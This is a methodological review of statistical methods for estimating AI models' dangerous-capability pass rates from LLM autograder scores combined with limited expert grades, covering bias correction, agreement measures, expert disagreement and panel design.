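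*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines when corrected estimates become unreliable and suggests first checking Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. Rogan-Gladen divides by J, so a small J magnifies every error. The invented autograder has a J of 0.75. If its sensitivity were 70% and its specificity 60%, J would be 0.3, and the Rogan-Gladen error with 100 grades would be 16 points, compared with 3.9 points for the weighted method.

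Fiedler found values that low when two language models judged answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. J ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 in mathematics and from 0.09 to 0.53 in biology, depending on the judge and the model that had answered.

In Fiedler's simulations of model comparisons, the weighted method's 95% intervals covered the true difference close to 95% of the time, even with poor judges. Rogan-Gladen intervals covered it too rarely, even at moderate J, when the correction for both models used error rates measured on only one of them. Fiedler advises treating every estimate with more caution when J is low, instead of just switching methods. This advice is reasonable for Rogan-Gladen but less necessary for the weighted method, because with a poor autograder the best weight is close to zero and the method becomes an ordinary estimate from the expert grades alone, which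 is sound.

### When there are few expert grades

The evaluator has to estimate the best weight from the same grades the weight is meant to improve, and with few grades that estimate is noisy. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a software package that reduces this noise by pulling the estimated weight towards a more stable value, less strongly as the number of expert grades grows. The package reports no corrected results with fewer than 15 expert grades. For pass-or-fail data, it adapts the Wilson interval.

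Even with 100 grades, the sample in the invented evaluation has a 13% chance of containing none of the passes that the autograder missed. The upper limit of the normal interval would then be too low, as with stratified sampling.

Arawjo's simulations confirm that bootstrap intervals are usually too narrow with fewer than 100 items. Fiedler used the bootstrap throughout, which is practical because one procedure handles many designs. For a sample of about 100 grades, evalstats is probably safer to follow.

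As a rule of thumb, Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile at a squared correlation of at least 0.4 and too poor to use below 0.2. The invented autograder, at 0.43, barely qualifies. These limits may be too strict when each grade takes a specialist an hour. A squared correlation of 0.2 still gives a saving of 1.25, or 25 hours on 100 grades, although noise in the estimated weight would reduce this.

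The saving is also slightly smaller if the evaluator wants to know how the model would do on further runs of the same tasks, because the 1,000 outputs are then a sample too. Arawjo gives a formula for this case:

saving = 1/(1 − squared correlation × (1 − expert grades/all outputs)) = 1/(1 − 0.43 × 0.9) = 1.63

All of this requires a random sample, and the package includes a command that draws one. But it can't yet combine the correction with repeated runs of the same task, so it would need changes to handle the invented evaluation.

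Arawjo also tested the common practice of showing that a judge agrees well with people and then analysing its scores as if they were human. With ratings on a five-point scale, false findings of a difference were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on several standard measures, which researchers often call almost perfect. This is probably because a consistent judge has little random error, so even a small bias looks statistically significant. With pass-or-fail grades, better agreement reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

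### Setting limits on the autograder's errors

Another approach is to estimate the pass rate, sensitivity and specificity together, choosing the values that make all the observed grades most likely. In large samples, this maximum-likelihood method is as precise as the weighted correction. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) adds limits on how good or bad the judge can be, so that a small sample can't lead to an implausible answer.

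These limits come from the expert grades. For example, if the autograder flags 18 of the 20 outputs that experts passed, the method allows a sensitivity of about 78% to 94%, the 75% Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, which is like having 110 expert grades instead of 100. Applying it separately to groups of outputs with similar autograder confidence reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative.

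The limits on the judge's error rates may exclude the true rates. Shen and colleagues analyse a simplified version in which the evaluator fixes these rates at slightly wrong values. The resulting bias remains however many grades the evaluator collects, so the method may be more accurate than the alternatives when there are few grades but less accurate when there are many. At a pass rate of 20%, a mistake about specificity causes four times as much bias as an equal mistake about sensitivity, because there are four times as many fails as passes.

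Their proofs don't cover the version they recommend, which uses the same expert grades to set the limits and to compute the estimate. Their main experiments measure squared error but not how often an interval contains the true rate, which matters more for a release decision.

### Testing against a threshold

Sometimes the evaluator only needs to know whether the pass rate is below a threshold. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that it is at or above the threshold unless the data show otherwise, which is the right default for a dangerous capability. The method converts the threshold to the autograder's scale and then lowers it to allow for uncertainty.

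If the model were exactly at the 25% threshold, the autograder would flag 0.90 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 0.75 = 33.75% of outputs. To conclude at the 5% level that the model is below the threshold, the evaluator needs the flagged share to be below about 27.6%, after allowing for uncertainty in the automatic grades and in the estimated sensitivity and specificity. The autograder flagged 30%, so the evaluator can't conclude this. If sensitivity and specificity were known exactly, the cutoff would be about 31.3%, and 30% would be low enough. Feng and colleagues call this difference the oracle gap and found it in every practical method they compared.

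They acknowledge that their test is less likely than prediction-powered inference to clear a model that is below the threshold, but evaluators can use it to see which kind of judge error is causing the problem. They also claim that it keeps the risk of clearing an unsafe model at the chosen level in samples of any size. That claim deserves some caution when there are few expert passes, because the cutoff relies on a bell curve and estimated error rates. With 20 expert passes, there is a 12% chance that the autograder flags them all. The estimated sensitivity is then 100%, and the formula treats that estimate as certain.

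| Source | Preferred method | When to distrust the result |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Weighted prediction-powered inference or its equivalent | Few grades, because the precision formulas assume large samples |
| Fiedler | Check J first; the weighted method held up best | J near zero, or error rates borrowed from another model |
| Arawjo | Weighted method with a stabilised weight | Fewer than 15 expert grades, or a sample that isn't random |
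| Shen and colleagues | Maximum likelihood with limits on judge errors | Limits that exclude the judge's true error rates |
| Feng and colleagues | Threshold test using estimated error rates | Few expert passes, so sensitivity is uncertain |

For the invented evaluation, the weighted method is the sensible default. It is simple enough for an outsider to check, and a bad autograder makes its estimates only slightly worse.

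### How many expert grades to buy

The same mathematics can help before grading starts. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* treats the evaluation as a two-stage sample in which every output gets an automatic grade and some also get an expert grade. Its estimator adds inverse-probability weights to prediction-powered inference, so it also works when experts are more likely to grade some outputs than others.

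The evaluator first works out how many expert grades would be enough without an autograder. Call this number *n*\*. With *N* automatic grades and a squared correlation of *ρ*², the paper's variance formula implies that the number of expert grades needed is:

*n* = *n*\* × (1 − *ρ*²) / (1 − *ρ*² × *n*\*/*N*)

In the paper's example, *n*\* is 200 and the squared correlation is 0.7. With 2,000 automatic grades, 65 expert grades are enough. An evaluator with 100 expert grades needs only 400 automatic ones.

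The invented autograder is less helpful. Suppose the evaluator wants a standard error of 2 points for the model's pass rate on these 20 tasks. That would take 400 expert grades without the autograder and 276 with it. Running the model another 1,000 times would reduce the number to 250, saving 26 hours of expert time. Even with unlimited automatic grades, the evaluator would still need 229 expert grades, the minimum given by *n*\* × (1 − *ρ*²).

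The evaluator has to guess the correlation in advance, usually from a pilot or an earlier model. A pilot of 30 outputs would include only about six passes, so the guess will be rough. An evaluator who plans for a squared correlation of 0.6 when the true value is 0.43 will collect 211 expert grades and get a standard error of about 2.2 points instead of 2. This error is tolerable as long as the evaluator calculates the final interval from the actual grades, not the planning assumption.

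## How well autograders match experts on these tasks

How much expert time an autograder saves depends on how closely its grades follow the experts'. The invented autograder's error rates were chosen for convenience, and evaluators have published few measurements for real autograders on long biology answers. AISI and RAND have done the most relevant work.

### How AISI scores a long-form task

AISI's autograder gives each solution a score from 0 to 10 for how likely it is to succeed if someone follows it as written. The autograder checks the rubric's requirements for each score, starting from the lowest, and stops at the first one the solution fails. On the petunia task, a solution earns at least 1 point if it identifies the enzyme that the pesticide disables and puts the gene for a resistant version in the chloroplast, a part of the cell whose DNA does not spread through pollen. Higher scores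 require laboratory details and advice on what to do if something goes wrong. Solutions that score 5 or more count as feasible, while a lower score means that something fundamental is missing.

Two solutions can both score 2 because they lack the same component, even though adding it would raise one to 3 and the other to 8. To tell them apart, the autograder also gives partial credit. It treats the requirements as one long list of items, each worth 1 to 4 points, and awards points for every item the solution includes.

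The autograder grades each solution ten times, and Pencharz and colleagues report the median. This protects against a stray grade, but not against a mistake that the autograder makes most of the time. If the runs are independent and each has a 20% chance of missing an unmet requirement, the chance that at least six of the ten miss it is less than 1%. If each run has an 80% chance of missing it, the chance that at least six do is 97%. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study of two small models whose grades were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of a human panel.

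As a check, AISI then has two experts grade five solutions per task, randomly selected from those the autograder scored as feasible.

### Why experts downgraded the petunia plans

On the petunia task, the autograder scored 86% of solutions from o1-preview (a 2024 OpenAI model) and 61% of solutions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet as feasible. Experts graded a small sample of the solutions the autograder had scored as feasible and downgraded more than 70% of that sample.

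A common reason the autograder and the experts disagreed was the vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the chloroplast. The rubric required a solution to name a specific vector, but many solutions only called for a generic one. The autograder was more lenient about this than the experts.

The experts applied the same rubric as the autograder and did not use their own discretion, so the disagreement was about whether a plan met a written requirement, not whether the plan would work. Pencharz and colleagues question whether naming the vector makes success more likely. If any competent reader could choose a suitable vector, the lenient grade may be the better guide to how dangerous a similar plan would be. The researchers suggest either dropping the requirement or stating in the rubric that a generic vector is wrong, depending on what the experts think.

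A downgrade also doesn't always make a solution infeasible. Solutions that score at least 5 count as feasible, so one that drops from 8 to 6 still qualifies. Pencharz and colleagues don't report how many solutions fell below 5, so we can't multiply 86% by the 30% that kept their scores to conclude that about a quarter of o1-preview's solutions were feasible. The sample was also small. If the experts checked only five solutions, "more than 70%" means at least four, and the exact 95% confidence interval for four out of five is 28% to over 99%.

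Pencharz and colleagues say the autograder's results have correlated strongly with expert grades, but only after several rounds of changes to the rubric and prompt. Little of that work carries over to a new task. Even after the changes, the autograder occasionally gave credit for information not in the solution, and it could not check facts. An evaluator who revises a rubric this way should measure agreement on new solutions, because the revised wording will fit the solutions that prompted the changes.

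AISI also tested selected protocols in a laboratory and found them feasible, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. This is stronger evidence than grading the protocols against the rubric again, because a laboratory test can show that a rubric requirement was unnecessary. But if AISI selected only high-scoring protocols, the test can't show whether any low-scoring ones would also have worked.

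### What a check of flagged outputs misses

It makes sense for AISI to check the solutions that look feasible, because those have the most serious implications. However, these checks can reveal only the autograder's false positives. In the invented pool, they would show that about 60% of the flagged outputs pass, but they would not reveal the 20 passes the autograder missed.

The experts would find the same 60% if the unflagged outputs contained 200 passes instead of 20, but the true pass rate would then be 38%. Checking only flagged outputs can lower the autograder's estimate but never raise it, so the evaluator risks underestimating a dangerous capability.

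Revising the rubric after such checks could make this worse. Suppose the evaluator tightens the rubric, and the autograder then flags only 150 outputs, of which 135 would pass. The share of flagged outputs that pass rises from 60% to 90%, but the number of missed passes also rises, from 20 to 65. The experts still don't see any of the missed passes, so the change looks like a big improvement.

The evaluator therefore has to send the experts some unflagged outputs too, and a handful won't be enough because so few unflagged outputs pass. The evaluator can use AISI's partial credits to help choose them. A solution that scores 2 out of 10 but earns most of the partial credits may have failed one requirement because it took a valid route that the rubric didn't cover, or because the autograder overlooked a step. The evaluator can sample such solutions more heavily, as long as the final estimate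 adjusts for their selection probabilities.

Experts who check only flagged outputs also can't be blinded to the autograder's verdicts, since those who know how the outputs were chosen know that the autograder passed them all. *LabCompiler* (2026), a study of how well models turn imperfect protocols into executable ones, had experts check 30% of the responses that language models had scored. Two experts graded each sampled response with the same rubric as the autograders, without seeing the autograders' scores or knowing which model had written the response.

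### RAND's autograders

Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, used an autograder to score 11 language models on protocols for common laboratory techniques that someone could use to make proxies for biological threats. In preliminary investigations, the autograder applied the grading rubrics as well as human experts did, but the researchers say that decisive conclusions would require a more rigorous study of its accuracy.

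They also plan to address problems with their rubrics, including how to handle the order of steps. Order matters because a checklist could give full marks to a protocol that has all the right steps in the wrong order. The highest-scoring models were GPT-4 and Claude Opus 3, so the study can't show whether the autograder would be as accurate on the much better protocols that current models write.

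Other RAND researchers later reused BioTAQ, a dataset from this work. It has 48 answers written by Mistral-7B, a small open model, and three biologists with doctorates graded each one. A dataset this small gives only a rough estimate of how well an autograder matches experts. If an autograder and the experts gave the same pass-or-fail verdict on 43 of the 48 answers, or 90%, the 95% Wilson interval for their agreement would run from 78% to 95%.

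Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, used BioTAQ and three other datasets to compare five ways of setting up an autograder:

- **Single rubric:** the model receives the whole rubric and the answer in one prompt and returns a grade.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric to make it clearer and more detailed.
- **List of items:** the autograder checks each item separately and adds up the points.
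- **Criteria decomposition:** a model breaks the rubric into smaller criteria, and a program finds weights for them.
- **Prompt optimisation:** a program called DSPy searches for the prompt that gives the smallest grading error on practice examples.

The researchers measured the autograder's error as the average distance between its grade and the experts' grade, as a percentage of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 6, an error of 4% is about a quarter of a point. The table gives the results with GPT-4.1 as the autograder.

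| Dataset | Outputs | Graders per output | Error with single rubric | Error with the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE (school essays) | 235 | 2 or 3 | 13.4% | 13.1% to 20.2% |
| HarmBench (responses to harmful requests) | 596 | 3 | 9.8% | 23.5% to 46.9% |
| BioTAQ (biology answers) | 48 | 3 | 12.0% | 12.2% to 14.4% |
| TwistDNA (logs of AI agents ordering DNA) | 70 | 1 | 3.8% | 8.6% to 18.8% |

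The simplest method was the best or nearly the best on every dataset. Dev and colleagues suspect that prompt optimisation did badly because it fitted the practice examples too closely. Language models had written and graded those examples, with an expert correcting any grades that looked wrong. Weaker graders sometimes benefited from more structure. On BioTAQ, checking one item at a time reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%. For GPT-4.1 on the same dataset, the differences between methods are too small to interpret, since the 95% interval for the single rubric alone runs from 8.6% to 16.3%.

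Dev and colleagues highlight that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but this figure compares the tested models with weaker autograders. On TwistDNA, the error was 9 points lower than with GPT-4.1 nano, a smaller and cheaper model. On HarmBench, it was 21 to 25 points lower than with Prometheus, a grading model built on a much older base. The reduction mostly shows the benefit of a better grading model, because the weaker autograders also used the single-rubric prompt.

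The researchers also compared the autograder with non-experts. Three research assistants with at most introductory college biology each graded all 48 BioTAQ answers, and three administrative assistants each graded 47 essays. After adjusting for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than the non-experts' on the essays and 1.5 points lower on the biology answers. Only the difference on the essays was statistically significant. The researchers calculated that the biology comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 8 points or more.

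GPT-4.1 graded the biology answers in 16 seconds for about $0.16, while each research assistant took four hours and cost $240. That is a strong argument for replacing non-expert graders, but it is little help in deciding whether to replace specialists. The study also doesn't show whether the autograder came as close to the experts' average grade as another expert would have.

The five grading models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the mini versions of both, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all of which are now old. Dev and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, because they cost more and their grades were less reproducible. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes on the same 48 answers. But the protocols it would have to grade now would also be better, and their remaining errors may be harder to spot.

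### Tests with newer models

*BIABench* (2026) tests AI agents on biological image analysis and uses Claude Sonnet 5 as the autograder. An expert checked a sample of the autograder's grades on individual rubric items. The autograder failed 48 of the 671 items that the expert passed, and passed 68 of the 251 that the expert failed. Its sensitivity was therefore 93% and its specificity 73%.

These mistakes nearly cancelled out. The expert passed 73% of the items and the autograder passed 75%. This close match depends on most items being passes, so it doesn't show that the autograder is very accurate. If experts would pass only 20%, as in the invented evaluation, an autograder with the same error rates would pass about 40%.

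The autograder and the expert agreed on 97% of critical items. But the expert marked only 8 of the 221 critical items as failed, and the autograder caught four of those. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.52. The four out of eight is more informative than the 97% about whether an autograder can find fatal mistakes, although eight failures are too few to estimate a rate well.

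The agreement figures also leave out items that either grader declined to judge. The autograder abstained on 20% of items, and the expert judged 163 of those. The expert gave failing grades to 41% of these 163, compared with 27% of the items that both graders judged. So the autograder was more likely to skip items that should fail, and the reported agreement doesn't measure how it would have graded them.

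How well an autograder matches experts can also depend on whether a person or a model wrote the answer. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini graded solutions by both people and language models. Its scores for the correctness of the result correlated with human reviewers' scores at 0.76 on solutions by people, but only 0.62 on solutions by models. An evaluator who validates an autograder on human answers may therefore overestimate how well it will grade a model's plans.

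Rubric format may also affect agreement. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) reports that agreement between human and automatic graders, where 1 is perfect, was 0.72 to 0.76 on yes-or-no criteria but about 0.53 to 0.57 when graders could give partial credit. The researchers conclude that partial credit makes grading more ambiguous. Part of the drop is probably because graders are less likely to agree by chance with three options than with two.

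None of these tests involved dangerous biology, so an evaluator can't use them to judge how far to trust an autograder on tasks in that field. But they suggest that newer models still make enough mistakes to need checking.

### High correlation, wrong pass rate

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, and it ignores any constant difference between them. Suppose experts score 1,000 outputs out of 10, never giving more than 9, and an autograder always gives one point more than they do. The correlation is 1, but the autograder can still overestimate the pass rate. If outputs need at least 5 points to count as feasible, and the experts give 200 outputs at least 5 and another 100 exactly 4, the autograder will score 300 as feasible, making the estimated pass rate 30% instead of 20%.

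Similarly, an autograder for the petunia task that always ignored the missing vector name might pass far too many solutions, but its scores could still correlate with the experts' if it ranked solutions well on everything else.

An autograder can also correlate highly with experts just by making easy distinctions. Suppose half the outputs are hopeless, and both the experts and the autograder give each of them 1 point. The other half are serious attempts, to which the experts give 4, 5 or 6 points equally often, while the autograder picks one of those three scores at random. The correlation across all outputs is 0.92, yet the autograder and the experts disagree about whether the output is feasible on 44% of the serious attempts.

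Conversely, an autograder can give a fairly good average for the outputs tested but be a poor guide to individual ones. In *BenGER*, the autograder's score for a solution was typically about 11 points away from the reviewers' average, but its average over all solutions differed from theirs by only 0.01 points. In *BIABench*, the autograder's scores for whole runs had a correlation of only 0.54 with the expert's, but were just 0.02 higher on average.

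*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a benchmark of changes to published laboratory protocols, compared two autograders. They gave the same grade 81.2% of the time and were almost never more than one level apart. But one scored answers 5.7 percentage points higher on average, and 10.6 points higher when the same model had written the answers. In a comparison between models, that extra margin could look like a difference in capability. The benchmark can't show which autograder was more accurate, because it did not compare them with experts.

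*HelpBench* (2026), a test of advice on privacy and security, refined its autograder until its correlation with human scores stopped improving. That is reasonable for an autograder meant to rank answers, but an evaluator who needs a pass rate should count wrong passes and wrong fails in a random sample, because the difference between them determines how far off the autograder's pass rate will be. In the invented pool, 120 wrong passes minus 20 wrong fails gives the 10-point error.

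## When experts disagree

The calculations so far have treated one expert's grade as correct. But a second expert might grade the same plan differently, and the evaluator needs to know why before deciding which grade to use.

### Four reasons for two different grades

Suppose two bakers grade the recipe that dissolves the yeast in boiling water, and only one of them passes it.

Experts may disagree because one of them misread the output, as when a baker reads "boiling" as "warm". Different experts rarely make the same mistake on the same output, so averaging several experts' grades of it removes most of this error.

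One baker may be stricter than the others and want more detail before passing any recipe. Having that baker grade more recipes doesn't help, because the same strictness affects every grade. Averaging grades from more bakers helps, unless they are all too strict or all too lenient.

Experts may disagree because one of them knows a relevant fact that another doesn't. If two bakers grade a bread recipe that calls for boiling water, for example, perhaps only one of them knows that boiling water kills yeast. Averaging their grades then mixes a right answer with a wrong one. Adding more bakers only shows how many of them know about yeast, so they would do better to explain their reasons to each other.

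Experts may agree about how much a model's answer would help someone but disagree about whether that much help is dangerous. One biologist might count only complete instructions as dangerous help, while another would count anything that saves a month of searching. The average of their grades doesn't measure danger under either definition, so the evaluator has to choose one and write it into the rubric.

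### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of outputs to which two experts give the same grade. It tends to look impressive when passes are rare. Suppose two experts grade the same 100 outputs:

| | Expert B passes | Expert B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A passes | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Expert A fails | 3 | 94 | 97 |
| Total | 4 | 96 | 100 |

The experts agreed on 95% of the outputs. But of the six outputs that at least one expert passed, they agreed on only one.

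Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement they would reach by chance if each expert kept the same pass rate but handed out passes at random. Here, chance agreement is 0.03 × 0.04 + 0.97 × 0.96 = 0.9324, so:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.95 − 0.9324) / (1 − 0.9324) = 0.26

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the experts had each passed about half of the outputs and still disagreed on five, kappa would have been 0.90.

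Kappa can be low even when experts grade carefully. Suppose each expert independently gives the wrong grade to 2.5% of outputs. They will agree on about 95% of outputs whatever the true pass rate, but kappa will be 0.90 if half of the outputs deserve a pass and 0.42 if only 2% do. Comparing kappas between tests with very different pass rates is therefore misleading, and an evaluator should publish the counts alongside kappa.

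The low value is still a useful warning, because at a true pass rate of 2% these experts would pass about 4.4% of outputs, more than twice as many as they should.

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of graders, even if some of them skip some outputs:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

For pass-or-fail grades, disagreement is the share of pairs of grades that differ, and chance disagreement is the share that would differ if all the grades were paired at random. In the table above, alpha is also 0.26. For numerical scores, a common measure of disagreement is the squared distance between two scores, which counts a 3 and a 9 as a much larger disagreement than a 3 and a 4.

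Alpha is lower when one expert grades more harshly than another, even if they rank the plans identically. For example, if one expert gives three plans 4, 5 and 6 points and another gives them 7, 8 and 9, alpha is −0.29, which is worse than chance. Subtracting three points from each of the second expert's scores raises it to 1. We therefore can't tell from a low alpha whether experts noticed different things in the plans or just applied different standards.

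### What a small panel adds to the error

Suppose that several experts each grade the same number of outputs, and the evaluator wants the pass rate that a typical expert would give. The variance of the estimate has three parts:

variance = output variance / number of outputs + grader variance / number of graders + leftover variance / number of grades

Output variance measures how much the outputs differ in quality. It includes differences between tasks, which need separate treatment if the estimate is for a wider family of tasks. Grader variance measures how much experts differ in severity. The remaining noise includes careless mistakes and an expert's individual reaction to a particular plan.

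If experts' severity has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, three experts reading the same outputs might pass 10%, 20% and 30% of them. Averaging the grades of a panel of three then leaves a standard error of 10/√3, or 5.8 points, from differences in severity. Grading more outputs doesn't reduce this error, even if the panel grades all 1,000 in the invented evaluation.

To compare designs, suppose a single grade has a variance of 0.16, of which 0.12 comes from outputs, 0.01 from graders and 0.03 from leftover noise.

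| Design | Grades | Error without severity (points) | Error with severity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 graders, 100 outputs graded once | 100 | 3.9 | 7.0 |
| 3 graders, 50 outputs graded twice | 100 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| 3 graders, 400 outputs graded once | 400 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 10 graders, 100 outputs graded once | 100 | 3.9 | 5.0 |

For a fixed number of grades, grading each output once gives a more precise average than grading half as many outputs twice. The leftover noise is the same in both designs, but the first covers twice as many outputs. Spreading 100 grades over ten experts instead of three reduces the error more than collecting 300 extra grades from the original three.

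In practice, the evaluator also has to estimate how much experts vary in severity, and three experts provide little information about that. Treating their pass rates as three data points gives a 95% interval of about plus or minus 30 percentage points, because the standard error is multiplied by 4.3 instead of 2. Evidence about how much experts differed in earlier evaluations could narrow the interval considerably.

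Some double grading is still necessary. With one grade per output, the evaluator can't tell whether a surprising grade reflects an unusual plan or an expert's mistake. Shared outputs also make it easier to compare how strictly experts grade. The difference between two experts' pass rates has an error of about 12 points if they each grade a separate set of 20 outputs, but about 5.5 points if they grade the same 20, because differences between outputs no longer affect the comparison.

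One compromise is to grade 80 outputs and have a second expert regrade 20 of them. Ignoring severity, this raises the error from 3.9 to 4.3 points. The experts would probably disagree on only one or two of the 20, so the estimate of the noise would be rough. Choosing more of the 20 from outputs the autograder flagged would give more disagreements to learn from, as long as the evaluator weights the regraded outputs correctly.

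### Averages and majority votes

The simplest way to combine several grades of the same output is to average them or take a majority vote. This assumes that experts make independent mistakes and that most of them are right about most outputs. If each of three experts has an 80% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, a majority will spot it about 90% of the time. If the flaw is obscure and each expert has only a 30% chance, a majority will spot it about 22% of the time, which is worse than asking a single expert.

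A majority can therefore be wrong when few experts have the decisive knowledge. It can also reject a workable plan, for example if two of three bakers fail the sourdough recipe because they don't know that a starter can replace packaged yeast. The evaluator could let any one expert fail a plan, which would catch the obscure flaw 66% of the time. But if each expert also wrongly objects to 10% of workable plans, the panel would reject 27% of those plans, and the evaluation would understate the danger.

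### Letting experts compare reasons

The Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, can help when experts disagree because they know different things. Experts first grade alone and give their reasons. An organiser circulates the grades and reasons without names, and the experts then grade again, sometimes over several rounds. Anonymity makes experts less likely to defer to the most senior member of the group.

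The method assumes that good arguments persuade people more than the wish to agree does. If one expert explains why step 6 would ruin the result, the others can check the reasoning. But an expert may also drop a correct minority view because everyone else seems confident. Grades from later rounds are no longer independent, so the evaluator should keep the first-round grades to measure severity and noise. Regrading takes fairly little time, since the experts have already spent 40 minutes reading each plan.

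Adjudication requires fewer grades because a further expert reads only the outputs on which the first two disagree. In the table of 100 outputs, that would take five more grades. This approach assumes that the adjudicator is right and that the first two experts are right whenever they agree. If each of them independently has a 70% chance of missing an unfamiliar but valid method, both will miss it 49% of the time, and the adjudicator won't see the output. Sending the adjudicator a few of the 94 outputs that both experts failed would test the second assumption.

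### Estimating who is reliable

In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a statistical model, which they applied to anaesthetists' assessments of patients. The model treats the true grade of each output as unknown and gives each expert a separate sensitivity and specificity. The method starts with a guess at the true grades, perhaps from a majority vote, and uses it to estimate each expert's error rates. It then uses the error rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

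The model's estimate can go against the majority of experts. Suppose that 20% of plans deserve a pass, one expert has 95% sensitivity and specificity, and two others have 60% for both. If the reliable expert passes a plan and the other two fail it, the odds that it deserves a pass are 0.25 × (0.95/0.05) × (0.40/0.60)² = 2.1, or a probability of 68%.

The basic model assumes that experts' mistakes are independent once the true grade is known, and that each expert is equally reliable on all plans with the same true grade. If two experts trained in the same laboratory and share a blind spot, the model will treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy and rate a colleague who disagrees as less accurate. The majority's mistake then distorts the estimated grades more than it would in a simple vote.

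The model also needs many outputs to be graded by more than one expert. With two experts, it has five unknowns (the pass rate and two error rates for each expert), but the four possible combinations of their grades give only three independent numbers. With three experts, there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers, which is just enough. Having three experts grade the same 33 outputs would use up the invented evaluation's budget, and only about seven of those outputs would be true passes, too few to estimate the three experts' sensitivities well.

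### Separating severity from noise

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, use a Bayesian regression to estimate several sources of disagreement at once. In one version, each score depends on an underlying number:

underlying number = overall average + grader effect + model effect + item effect + grader-by-item effect

Each item is a question put to the model and corresponds to a task. The grader effect is an expert's severity, meaning how strictly they grade overall. The grader-by-item effect shows whether an expert is unusually strict or lenient on a particular task, which might reflect a difference in knowledge.

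The regression also estimates the boundaries that divide the underlying scale into scores from 1 to 10. It therefore doesn't assume, as an ordinary average does, that the step from 5 to 6 is as large as the step from 9 to 10. Using an underlying scale also makes the effect of a grader's severity more realistic when passes are rare. On the scale for pass-or-fail grades, a shift in leniency that raises a 20% pass rate to 31% would raise a 2% pass rate only to about 3.6%.

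Another version assumes that human graders' severities come from one distribution and autograders' from another. Shrinkage toward each group's mean then keeps one or two odd grades from making an expert look extremely strict.

To explain low agreement, Dubois and colleagues simulated scores for two models that each answered four questions 25 times. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was below zero. When they used the fitted regression to simulate the scores without grader severity, alpha was much higher, so most of the disagreement came from consistent differences in how harshly graders scored. The method also gives a range for alpha instead of a single value.

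All these data were simulated, so the example can't show how much biologists differ in severity. Each grader also scored all 200 answers, which would take a specialist 200 hours in the invented evaluation. With 100 grades in total, the results would depend much more on the priors. The regression also can't identify which expert has the right standard. If the whole panel is too strict, adjusting everyone to the panel's average will leave the pass rate too low.

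### Plans with no single right grade

Even careful, well-informed experts would still disagree on some grades. On the petunia task, they could reasonably differ on whether a plan has to name its vector. Rubric phrases such as "saves expert meaningful time" are also open to interpretation. Researchers who study language-model judges call this rating indeterminacy, and they argue that treating only one grade as correct in such cases makes reasonable grades look like errors.

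When experts disagree, evaluators can ask them for every grade they consider reasonable instead of forcing them to choose one. Suppose that, out of 100 outputs, a pass is the only reasonable grade for 14, a fail is the only reasonable grade for 74, and both grades are reasonable for the other 12. The pass rate in the sample is then between 14% and 26%, depending on how those 12 are counted. This range is separate from sampling error, so grading more outputs would not shrink it.

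But the developer still has to decide whether to release the model, and a threshold of 25% falls inside that range. Someone has to choose how to count the 12 ambiguous outputs, preferably before seeing the grades. Counting them as passes is defensible because a missed danger can do more harm than a false alarm, even if the experts who would fail those plans aren't mistaken. It also helps to ask experts only factual questions, such as whether a competent reader could carry out step 6. The evaluator can then decide once, for all outputs, how much help is dangerous.

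### The expert ratings of Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic asked experts in virology, biosecurity, and chemical and biological defence to develop catastrophic scenarios with Claude Mythos 5.1. Each expert then rated their own scenario on the same scales used for Mythos Preview. On the uplift scale, which goes up to 4, 0 meant nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and 3 meant help comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist.

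Two chemistry experts put the model at the level of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The biology experts' median grade was 2, and those who had also tested the earlier Mythos 5 rated the new model equal or worse. The experts considered the scenarios largely feasible, and none put the model at the level of a world-leading expert.

*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, describes these ratings as close to a consensus. That is fair for the top of the scale, but not for chemistry. If the two higher chemistry ratings were both 3, the average of the three was 2, a score that none of the chemists gave. If we treat them as a random sample of chemists, the 95% interval around that average is plus or minus 4.3 points, which is wider than the whole scale. With ten chemists and the same spread, it would be about plus or minus 1.2 points.

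The design also makes it hard to explain the zero. Each expert rated a different scenario, so the low score could reflect a harder scenario, a stricter expert or less effective prompts. It could also reflect model errors that the other two chemists missed. This last explanation is plausible because Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors. If it is correct, using the median discards the best-informed rating. Having the chemists also grade one another's sessions, without seeing the original scores, would help distinguish these explanations.

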